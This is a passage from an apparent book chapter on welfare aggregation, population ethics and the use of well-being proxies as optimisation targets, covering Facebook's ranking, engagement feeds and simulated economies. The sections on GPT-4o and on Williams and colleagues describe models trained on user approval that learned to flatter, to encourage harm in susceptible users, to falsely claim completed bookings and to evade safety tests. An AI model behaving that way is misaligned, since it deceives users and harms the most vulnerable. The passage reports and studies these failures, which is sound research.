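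If 30% of respondents lowered their answers by 2 points in protest, the national average would fall by 0.6 points. Frey and Stutzer cite a study of West Germany in which a rise in regional unemployment from the sample's lowest level to its highest reduced private employees' life satisfaction by 0.56 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The protest could therefore look like a severe recession.

Governments would have more ways to cheat. Frey and Gallus suggest that officials could leave out prisoners, include tourists, reorder the questions or keep trying to reach only the non-respondents who are likely to be happy. They could also discard very low answers as insincere, or switch to a more flattering index.

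The evidence that governments would manipulate happiness figures comes from other statistics. Several European governments used accounting tricks to meet the deficit limits for joining the euro, and some countries have removed the long-term unemployed from their unemployment figures. The case that respondents would lie is weaker. They would lose nothing by lying, but they would also gain little, because one answer barely changes a national average. Frey and Gallus recommend publishing many indicators, since it is harder to distort all of them than to distort one.

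Frey and Stutzer also object that maximising a happiness index reduces citizens to "metric stations" that only report their feelings. People value having a say in decisions as well as liking the results, so a government that merely recorded their happiness could lower it. In *Happiness and Public Policy*, Stutzer (2019) still rejects maximising aggregate well-being, partly because it creates incentives to manipulate the figures.

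### Four ways to combine the numbers

Even with honest and fully comparable numbers, someone has to choose how to combine them. A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's welfare into one ranking or score for society. Suppose three people could have happiness levels of 10, 10 and 1, or 6 each. The first outcome has the higher total, 21 against 18, but the second is better for the worst-off person, so the ranking depends on which rule is chosen.

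| Rule | (10, 10, 1) | (6, 6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | **21** | 18 |
| Average | **7** | 6 |
| Minimum | 1 | **6** |
| Product | 100 | **216** |

The total and the average rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is fixed. Maximising the minimum, also called maximin, counts only the happiness of the worst-off person. The product is known as Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, who proposed multiplying the parties' gains to find a fair bargain. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so raising one person from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another from 5 to 10. The product is less extreme than the minimum. It ranks (10, 10, 1) above (2, 2, 2), by 100 to 8, while the minimum ranks (2, 2, 2) higher, by 2 to 1.

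The rules also depend on different properties of the measurements. Suppose the third person answers on a scale from 0 to 100 instead, so her 1 becomes 10 and her 6 becomes 60. The totals are then 30 and 72, which reverses their ranking, while the products are 1,000 and 2,160 and stay in the same order. The product's ranking therefore doesn't change when people use units of different sizes, but it does require a true zero. Adding 10 to everyone's level changes the products to 4,400 and 4,096 and reverses their ranking, whereas the totals still favour the unequal society by 3 points.

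### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The best-known argument for the total comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. It concerns choices between gambles, and it has three premises:

- Each person ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- Society also ranks gambles by the expected value of some score for each outcome.
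- If every person is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too.

Harsanyi proved that society's score must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. To see why other rules fail, suppose two people can either have a utility of 5 each for certain, or toss a fair coin that gives one of them 9 and the other 1. Each person's expected utility is 5 either way, so both are indifferent. The total is also the same either way, at 10. But the product is 25 for the certain outcome and 9 after the coin toss, and the minimum is 5 for the certain outcome and 1 after the toss. A society that used the product or the minimum as its score would therefore reject the coin toss, even though both people are indifferent to it.

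The theorem doesn't require the weights to be equal. Equal weighting needs a further premise of impartiality and a way to compare different people's utilities. In a separate argument, Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between societies, with an equal chance of becoming any member of the one they chose. If they maximised expected utility, they would choose the society with the highest average utility.

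Economists have challenged the premise about society's choices. Suppose two people are equally ill and there is one dose of medicine. Under Harsanyi's premises, tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to one of them, since either way one person recovers. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark also questioned what the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem measure. These utilities represent how people choose between gambles. Suppose someone would rather have a life she rates at 4 for certain than toss a coin between a 9 and a 1. The coin toss has a higher expected rating, 5, so her utilities must differ from the ratings she gives in a survey. The theorem therefore gives no direct support to adding up survey ratings.

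### Separate people and the utility monster

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up welfare ignores the separateness of persons. Someone who endures an hour at the dentist gets a benefit later that makes up for the pain. In the society with levels of 10, 10 and 1, the gains go to two people and the third gets nothing in return. Rawls thought that adding up welfare takes a way of choosing that makes sense only within one life and applies it to a whole society.

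Rawls's own principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group. It resembles maximizing the minimum, but it applies to things like income and opportunity rather than happiness. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that such a rule would justify enormous losses for most people in return for a tiny gain for the worst off. Maximizing total happiness can also favor the poor more than Rawls's objection suggests, because extra money usually does more for someone who has little. But if extra money did more for the rich, a defender of the total would have to support giving it to them instead.

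Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) illustrates such a change with a utility monster, which gains far more happiness from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Suppose two ordinary people each gain 1 point of happiness per loaf of bread, while the monster gains 5 points per loaf and never gets full. The table shows how each rule would divide twelve loaves.

| Rule | Loaves for each ordinary person | Loaves for the monster | Happiness of the three |
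|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 12 | 0, 0, 60 |
| Product | 4 | 4 | 4, 4, 20 |
| Minimum | 5.45 | 1.09 | 5.45, 5.45, 5.45 |

Maximizing total happiness starves the ordinary people, maximizing the product of everyone's happiness divides the bread equally, and maximizing the minimum gives the monster the least bread because it needs the least to be as happy as the others. A survey scale that stops at 10 would limit the monster's advantage, but only by treating all happiness above that level as the same.

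Derek Parfit doubted in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that anyone can really imagine a life millions of times better than ours, and people's reactions to one may be unreliable. But he pointed out that a huge number of ordinary beings could take the monster's place in the example, which is much easier to imagine.

### When the number of people can change

Suppose one population has a million people with a welfare of 90 each, and another has 100 million people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are only just worth living. Total welfare is 90 million in the first and 100 million in the second, so ranking by the total puts the second population higher. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) defines it as the claim that for any population in which everyone has the same very high welfare, there is a better population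 with very low positive welfare. Adding forty barely happy people to the society of five, as a total-maximiser would, is a small case of it.

Philosophers have tried many other rules. One subtracts a "critical level" from each person's welfare before adding, so lives barely worth living lower a population's total. Yew-Kwang Ng's rule multiplies average welfare by a number that grows more and more slowly as people are added. Theodore Sider's rule ranks people with positive welfare from best off to worst off and gives each successive person less weight. It treats people with negative welfare separately. The table gives an example of a problem with each rule. Negative numbers stand for lives worse than a neutral one.

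| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Total | 100 million people at 1 are better than 1 million at 90 |
| Average | With 100 people at 90, adding one person at −10 is better than adding 100 at 80 |
| Total above a critical level of 10 | Adding one person at −50 is better than adding 100 at 5 |
| Ng's rule | With one person at 100, adding one at −1 is better than adding two at 1 |
| Sider's rule, with each weight half the previous one | Two people at 12 and 7 are better than two at 10 |
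| Minimum | No number of excellent lives makes up for one life slightly below zero |

Arrhenius proved that every rule of this general kind has some such flaw. His theorem covers rules that rank all possible populations using only people's welfare, and it shows that none of them can meet six conditions:

- *Dominance.* If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.
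- *Addition.* If adding some people who are worse off than the existing population is bad, adding more people who are even worse off is at least as bad.
- *Minimal Non-Extreme Priority.* For some number n, adding n excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding n + 1 lives barely worth living.
- *No Repugnant Conclusion.*
- *No Sadistic Conclusion.* Adding people with bad lives is never better than adding people with good lives.
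- *No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.* An unequal population with a lower average is never better than an equal one of the same size.

The proof derives a contradiction from these conditions. In this example, excellent lives are at level 100 and lives barely worth living are at levels 1 to 4. Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion must accept that, for some number p, p excellent lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. Let q be the number n from the third condition, and let m be very large. Each population in the table is at least as good as the one below it.

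| Population | Members | Condition used |
|---|---|---|
| V | p + q + m people at 2 | No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion |
| W | p + q at 100, m at 1 | No Sadistic Conclusion |
| X | p + q at 100, one just below 0 | Minimal Non-Extreme Priority |
| Y | p at 100, q + 1 at 4 | Addition, with two others |
| Z | p at 100, q + m at 3 | |

So V is at least as good as Z. But V and Z are the same size and everyone in Z is better off than everyone in V, so by Dominance Z is better than V, which is a contradiction.

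Y can't be worse than Z. The p excellent lives alone are at least as good as any number of lives at 4, and a population the size of Z with everyone at 4 is at least as good as Z, which has a lower average. Z is therefore no better than the excellent lives alone. If Y were worse than Z, it would also be worse than the excellent lives alone, so adding the q + 1 people at 4 would be bad. By the Addition condition, adding the larger group at 3 would be at least as bad, which contradicts the assumption that Y is worse than Z.

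One way out is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, as J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg have done. A common defence is that people are bad at imagining huge numbers, and that a life barely worth living is still worth living. But Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves another theorem without assuming that the Repugnant Conclusion must be avoided. One of its conditions instead rules out what he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is harder to accept. By total happiness, a million people at −90 together with 200 million at 1 are better than a million at 90, because they add up to 110 million rather than 90 million. Someone could accept the original conclusion and reject this one by giving more weight to suffering, but the theorem shows that this view must violate one of the theorem's other conditions.

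Another way out is to say that some populations are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The 2000 proof fails unless all populations can be compared, though the 2011 theorem holds without that assumption. Arrhenius also doubts that someone who cares only about welfare could explain why a population of excellent lives and one of barely good lives should be incomparable.

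A more recent way around Arrhenius's theorems is to reject the assumption that a finite series of slight differences connects any two levels of welfare. If some lives are better than others by more than any number of small steps, a rule can give the better lives absolute priority and satisfy the theorems' conditions. Critics answer that real choices involve risk, and that a similar problem returns when small changes in probability replace small changes in welfare.

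The remaining option is to give up another condition, such as the ban on the Sadistic Conclusion. *Reconstructing Arrhenius* compares six of Arrhenius's theorems, and all of them rely on a version of dominance for equal populations. But dominance is the least promising condition to give up, because few people would deny that a population is better if everyone in it is better off.

### Is happiness all that matters?

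All these rules assume that welfare is the right thing to count, and happiness surveys also assume that welfare consists of feeling good or being satisfied. Frey and Stutzer doubt that happiness is everyone's ultimate goal. A single mother with several children, for instance, may care more about meeting her responsibilities than about how she feels.

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* also contains Nozick's best-known argument against counting only experiences. He imagines a machine that can give people any experience they want, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing it is all real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If so, hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves,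 leaves something out.

Felipe De Brigard tested another explanation, status quo bias, which is a preference for keeping things as they are. Plugging in means giving up one's present life, so people might refuse even if they don't care whether their experiences are real. De Brigard therefore reversed the choice in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In the version The Chronicle of Higher Education describes, a man in sunglasses comes to the door, apologises for a mistake, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want him to unplug you.

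De Brigard put this question to 72 American undergraduates and varied what he told them about their real lives. Of those told nothing, 54% wanted to leave the machine, compared with 13% of those told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison and about half of those told they would be multimillionaires in Monaco. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, more of them should have wanted to leave.

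De Brigard still defends this interpretation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), and adds that people already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But the results also give some support to Nozick. Status quo bias should make people stay, yet about half of those who didn't face prison chose to leave a life they had no particular reason to dislike. The reversed choice also differs from the original, since people who leave lose everyone they know and have to start again. The figures are rough because they come from 72 students split into three groups.

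Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, tried to remove status quo bias while keeping the choice closer to Nozick's. In his final version, people chose for a stranger whose life would change either way. The share who preferred the machine was 40 percentage points higher than for Nozick's original story. Weijers concludes that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine. However, removing that bias accounted for only 12 of the 40 points. Choosing for a stranger accounted for another 12, and removing irrelevant details, possibly including worries about the machine breaking down, accounted for 16.

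Hedonists can use these results to argue that refusing the machine doesn't prove that reality matters in itself. They can add that people learn to value truth and real friendship because these usually lead to happier lives, and then keep valuing them in an imaginary case where they don't make people happier. This weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't show that hedonism is true. Some philosophers reply that untrained respondents may misunderstand such a strange story and that experts' judgements should count for more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls this the expertise objection.

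Surveying people inside the machine could not settle the disagreement, because someone who would have refused to enter could still rate her life at 10 if a system had plugged her in without her knowledge.

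## What has happened when satisfaction or welfare was used as an objective?

Companies and researchers have trained systems on rough stand-ins for human well-being, such as conversation between friends, approval of a chatbot's answers and the incomes of simulated workers. Some of these objectives measured the wrong thing, some were measured too soon, and some combined different people's interests badly. A few did roughly what their designers hoped.

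### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed, the personalised stream at the centre of the site, with the stated aim of improving users' well-being. A month earlier, Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) had reviewed research and concluded that social media's effect on well-being depends on how people use it. Talking to friends seemed to do people good, while scrolling passively could make them feel worse.

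Mosseri (2018), who ran News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. This left less space for posts from publishers and businesses.

Facebook's ranking formula used predicted meaningful interactions as a proxy for well-being. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a post from Partnership on AI, which Facebook helps to fund, reconstructs the process. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of users which content they had found meaningful, trained a model to predict meaningful interactions, and ranked posts partly by those predictions. Earlier research had linked such interactions to well-being, but the post reports finding no public evaluation of whether the change made anyone happier.

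*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report drawing on internal documents, describes the points Facebook used to measure the change's success. The table applies some of those points to two invented posts, leaving out the multipliers for friends, group members and strangers.

| | Points each | Family photograph | Post that starts an argument |
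|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 | 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| Total points | | 400 | **1,520** |

The photograph gets more interactions than the argument, 215 against 120, but the argument scores almost four times as high. This scoring system can give a furious comment as many points as a kind one.

In autumn 2018, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while articles about animals and self-care did poorly. One BuzzFeed post making fun of white people had 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had a motive to complain because it had lost traffic after the change, but Facebook's own data scientists reached similar conclusions. They found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new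 ranking favoured. Political parties also adapted, and one Polish party estimated that the change had led it to raise the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%.

The change also had benefits. Users found content from people close to them more meaningful, and they spent less time on the site, as chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had predicted. But when Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse.

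The documents show that, besides improving well-being, Facebook wanted to reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. This second aim became important when staff proposed reducing the boost that the ranking gave to posts likely to attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing the boost for civic and health information also reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, however, Zuckerberg would not extend it more widely if that meant a significant loss of "meaningful social interactions", the measure that the change was meant to repair.

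Outside evidence points in the same direction but can't isolate the cause:

- About fourteen months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and that "angry" reactions dominated many pages. Nieman Lab, which reported the findings, cautioned that such content might have risen anyway.
- Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, followed American users' engagement with 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020. The gap between what liberals and conservatives read widened in two periods, and the quality of the news declined in both. The timing matched two major ranking updates, including the one in 2018.
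- Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party branches. Total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, even though Democrats posted more. The researchers thought the ranking might be responsible but found it difficult to be sure.

A more recent study suggests one way the ranking could have had this effect without being designed to favour politics. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected the lists of pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed and analysed posts from 2012 to 2023 from a sample of those pages. Political posts made up 18% of the total. The 2018 change raised their share sharply, mostly by reducing non-political content. The study covers what people could have seen from pages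 they followed, not what appeared on their screens.

The main problem was the measure. The research concerned conversations with people one cares about, but the points also rewarded quarrels between strangers. Even if friendly conversation makes people happier, increasing the number of comments may not, which is an example of the causal Goodhart described in an earlier section. Publishers and parties then learned what the ranking rewarded, so the measure was also subject to adversarial Goodhart. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the site existed. This is a fair objection to blaming the ranking for the state of American politics, but it doesn't explain why Polish parties changed their posts.

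Facebook later moved in the other direction. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examined more than 5 million posts from 40 American news organisations and concluded that ranking changes had greatly reduced their visibility.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Facebook's critics often say that people should get the posts they want instead of the posts that provoke them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how different the two are on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set was the first ten tweets from Twitter's own ranking, which predicted engagement such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet. The other was the ten most recent tweets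 from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing in advance which feed each came from.

The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. The figures come from the preprint of the same title by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023).

| Rating | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
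| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Most of these effects are small, but the last two rows count against using engagement as a measure of what people want. Twitter's experiments had shown that ranking by engagement made people spend more time on the site. Yet participants barely preferred the tweets it selected overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those a chronological feed would have shown them.

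Engagement ranking made readers both angrier and slightly happier, so a system that compared feeds only by how happy each tweet made people feel would have chosen the engagement feed over the chronological one, despite the added anger.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 depending on whether the person wanted to see more like it, and kept the ten with the highest scores. Compared with the engagement feed, it contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, and readers felt happier.

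The drawback is that the feed was less partisan almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, as people had asked, but about as much towards the other side.

The engagement feed used a poor measure because it treated a reaction to a tweet as a wish to see it. The third feed used a better measure, but its aggregation included only the reader's preferences, so the people whom a tweet insulted had no influence on where it appeared. When several tweets had equal scores, Milli and colleagues tried choosing the ones without hostility instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced the hostility without giving readers more content from their own side.

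The third feed was only a reconstruction from about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A real platform could choose from many more, perhaps including polite tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It is also unclear whether the effects on readers last. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram which found that the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months.

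### Changes that seem to have worked

In 2026, researchers at Northwestern University compared an engagement ranking, a chronological feed and a ranking of their own, using about 20 million posts over two months and weekly surveys of participants. Their ranking gave lower positions to people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured posts likely to lead to constructive dialogue. Northwestern University (2026) reports that this diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic content and that people enjoyed the platform as much as before. Part of the improvement may have come from better aggregation, because when every post competes on equal terms, someone who posts a hundred times a day gets a hundred chances to influence other people's feeds.

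Between 2012 and 2016, YouTube was trying to reach a billion hours of viewing a day, but it also decided to demote clickbait, videos whose titles promise more than they deliver. According to Partnership on AI, engagement fell at first, then recovered within a few months as people looked for more satisfying videos. A company that judged the change after two weeks might have cancelled it. YouTube later added "user satisfaction" to its objective but hasn't said exactly what this measures, so outsiders can't tell how well it works.

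Surveys can also serve commercial aims. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in the ranking can make users more likely to stay. The main difficulty is that people answer surveys far less often than they click, so a model has much less data on what they value than on what they click.

### The chatbot that flattered its users

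Chatbot companies can easily survey their users, who can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button after each reply. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on these buttons to its training. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began to withdraw it on Monday.

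OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed explanation, which it calls an early assessment. Several changes, including the new reward, better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial on their own. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery under control.

A small calculation shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' approval averages 0.4 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If approval has a weight w, the rewards are

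honest answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering answer: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

With a weight of 0.25, the honest answer scores 0.7 and the flattering answer scores 0.6. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher by the same margin, and the ranking switches at 0.375. Developers who raise the weight gradually would see nothing wrong with this pair of answers until they passed that point, after which training would push the model toward the flattering answer.

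OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. A small number of users seemed to like it, but this test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it tended to favour the same behaviour that the new reward encouraged. The company had no test for flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the test results were good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such judgements block a release even when the measurements look favourable.

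OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would in future give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The short time horizon is part of the explanation, since someone who enjoys hearing that a bad business plan is brilliant may feel differently when the business fails. But thumbs-up ratings were also a flawed measure, because they record whether people like an answer, and people can like a wrong answer for years without finding out that it was wrong.

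### Approval from people who are easy to mislead

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested this kind of training under controlled conditions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on conversations that simulated users had rated positively or negatively. Other language models played the users. The conversations covered four situations:

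- *Therapy.* Users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- *Bookings.* The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking.
- *Advice.* Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and the simulation had them enjoy it if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks.
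- *Politics.* Users revealed their opinions in their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

This took only a few rounds of training, even though the original model had behaved well in almost all of these conversations. It also happened with larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Not everyone would realistically reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some users in the therapy conversations easy to mislead and gave the model background information about each user. When just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others proper advice.

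Maximizing approval can reward harm even when few users approve of it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users approve only of harmful encouragement and the other 980 approve only of good advice. Good advice for everyone gets 980 approvals, and harmful encouragement for everyone gets 20. A model that can tell the groups apart gets all 1,000 by giving each group what it approves of. The whole gain comes from harming the people least able to protect themselves. This harm is hard to see in average approval, which rises only from 98% to 100%.

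Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either. In the version with 2% susceptible users, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but had little effect on the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking conversations, however, the trained model stopped telling the obvious lie that it had succeeded and began subtly talking people out of travelling, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

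These results show what training on approval can do, but they don't measure how often it happens with real people. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and they call the set-up of the advice conversations unrealistic. They argue that their results matter if even a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback. The GPT-4o episode makes that assumption more plausible, although OpenAI reported that the model flattered users in general, not that it targeted particular ones.

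The experiment also complicates OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction. Most of the simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the model received approval before any harm showed. Counting later ratings would help if users noticed the harm and complained. But a longer horizon also rewards a system for changing its users, an incentive Krueger and colleagues studied on a simulated news site. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as long-term training methods improve. Their own attempts to train over up to ten steps were too unstable to test this.

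### A tax policy for simulated workers

A government's objective has to cover everyone at once. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in a simulated economy. AI agents learned to earn income while avoiding too much work, and another agent, the planner, learned to set their taxes. The planner faced a trade-off because higher taxes can make incomes more equal but may also discourage work.

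In one version, the planner's objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Equality ranges from 0, when one person has everything, to 1, when everyone has the same. The table shows how this works with invented figures.

| Taxes | Productivity | Equality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Moderate | 80 | 0.7 | **56** |
| High | 50 | 1 | 50 |

Multiplying equality by output prevents the planner from ignoring either one, since complete inequality or zero output would give a score of zero. It also sets the trade-off between them, so the planner accepts a 10% fall in output whenever equality rises by more than about 11%. Economics doesn't determine that rate, and someone who cares more about poverty than about inequality might want a different formula.

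Training the workers and the planner together is difficult because each keeps changing the conditions in which the other learns. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Zheng and colleagues let the workers adapt to random taxes before training the planner. Unlike the property website in the earlier example, the planner can learn to allow for its own influence on the workers, because it gets its reward after they have responded.

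The main baseline was a tax formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a simple one-step economy, where theory gives the best answer, the learned taxes matched Saez's solution to within statistical noise. Zheng and colleagues report that the learned taxes did substantially better than the baselines in more complex economies that changed over time, both on the trade-off between equality and productivity and on a utilitarian objective. An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), also reports that the taxes still performed well when workers responded strategically.

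So this system did well on its objective. But according to the survey, the ranking of tax policies depends on which social welfare function the designers choose, and the results assume people can respond only in ways the simulation includes. If simulated workers can't emigrate or lobby for an exemption, for example, the planner never learns that high taxes might lead real people to do so. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), the project's own researchers call the work a proof of concept and say they do not endorse using the learned policies in the real world.

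### A redistribution rule that won the vote

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used people's votes instead of a welfare formula like the one the AI Economist's designers had chosen. People played an investment game for real money. They started with unequal amounts and could keep their money or put some into a shared fund, which grew and was then paid back to the group. Koster and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find the rule for dividing the fund that a majority of players would prefer.

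Players tried two rules, one designed by the AI and one by people, and then voted. A majority chose the AI's rule. It was also more popular than a range of standard rules and than rules that human players had designed. It reduced the initial inequality and penalised free riders, the players who kept their money while benefiting from other people's contributions.

These two aims can conflict, but a simple rule can serve both. Suppose one player starts with 10 coins and another with 2, each contributes 2, and the fund doubles the total to 8. An equal split leaves the richer player with 12 and the poorer with 4. If the fund instead pays each player in proportion to the share of their own coins they contributed, the poorer player gets five times as much from it as the richer one, because the poorer gave everything and the richer gave a fifth. The richer player then ends up with about 9.3 coins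 and the poorer with 6.7. The richer player could get more back by contributing more.

Voting avoids some problems with happiness surveys. Nobody has to decide whether one person's rating of 7 equals another's, and players who vote for a rule they dislike may lose real money. But a majority vote records only which option each person prefers, not how strongly they prefer it. If a rule gives three players 1 coin each and costs two others 10 coins each, it wins by three votes to two, even though the group loses 17 coins overall.

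That didn't happen here, perhaps partly because the players could see how much they earned under each rule and had little else to consider. In real politics, people vote on policies whose effects take years to appear, often without having lived under the alternative. Those policies also affect children and others who can't vote.

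## Who should choose a society-wide objective, and must there be a single one?

The players in Koster and colleagues' game could vote on the rule, but in most cases whoever builds a system chooses its objective. The economist Maximilian Kasy (2025), in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, argues that the real conflict over AI is about this choice. When people object to a system, he writes, it has usually done what its owners wanted. For example, an employer may use AI to filter out job applicants who seem likely to join a union. The applicants object to the purpose, and a more accurate prediction would make things worse for them. Kasy concludes that the important conflicts are between groups of people with different interests, not between people and machines.

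### Who controls the objective

According to Kasy, the objective is in the hands of those who control the "means of prediction", which are data, computing power, expertise and energy. Few organisations can afford enough of these. He cites a formula that researchers at Google DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022:

prediction loss = A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28 + L₀

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, A and B are constants, and L₀ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its data became. Halving the first term takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 12 times as much text. The computing needed grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so halving both terms takes about 90 times as much computing. Kasy argues that this race for scale has shut out everyone except large companies.

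Giving people property rights over their data would not return control to them. Suppose a health insurer learns from patients' records which publicly known traits predict a disease, using a method that hides whether any one patient took part. No patient loses by sharing her record, because the insurer would find the same pattern without it. But the insurer can then refuse cover to everyone with those traits, including people who shared nothing. Kasy therefore wants collective control, in which the people affected by a system help to choose its objective. They could do this through randomly selected panels, like juries, that meet regularly, or through "liquid democracy", in which everyone can vote on each issue or delegate the vote to someone else. In his book *The Means of Prediction* (2025), he applies the idea to workplaces and global institutions as well as national governments.

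A critic could reply that nobody votes on how companies make breakfast cereal, because customers can buy something else. The insurance example is a fairly good answer to this, since the people who lose cover are not the insurer's customers. But the problem may not be special to AI. A factory that pollutes a river also harms people who never bought anything from it, and much of Kasy's argument would apply to any powerful company.

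Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, objects that Kasy's book concentrates on predictive AI and leaves open what happens with generative systems and autonomous agents. Kasy does discuss language models, describing their objective as a weighted mixture of predicting the next word and earning good ratings from people. He thinks the owners' values enter mainly through the ratings. But a panel of citizens that approved this mixture would know little about what the model would do if asked to run a business. The agent that ran past the coin is also a problem for Kasy, because it pursued something nobody had chosen. Democratic control of the objective would settle whose purposes a system is meant to serve, but engineers would still have to make the system serve them.

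A democratic process also has to define its members. In *The Political Economy of AI* (2024), Kasy asks whether social welfare should cover citizens, residents or all living people, and whether it should include future generations and animals. Voters can't settle this neutrally, since somebody has to decide beforehand who may vote.

### Pooled judgements as a vote

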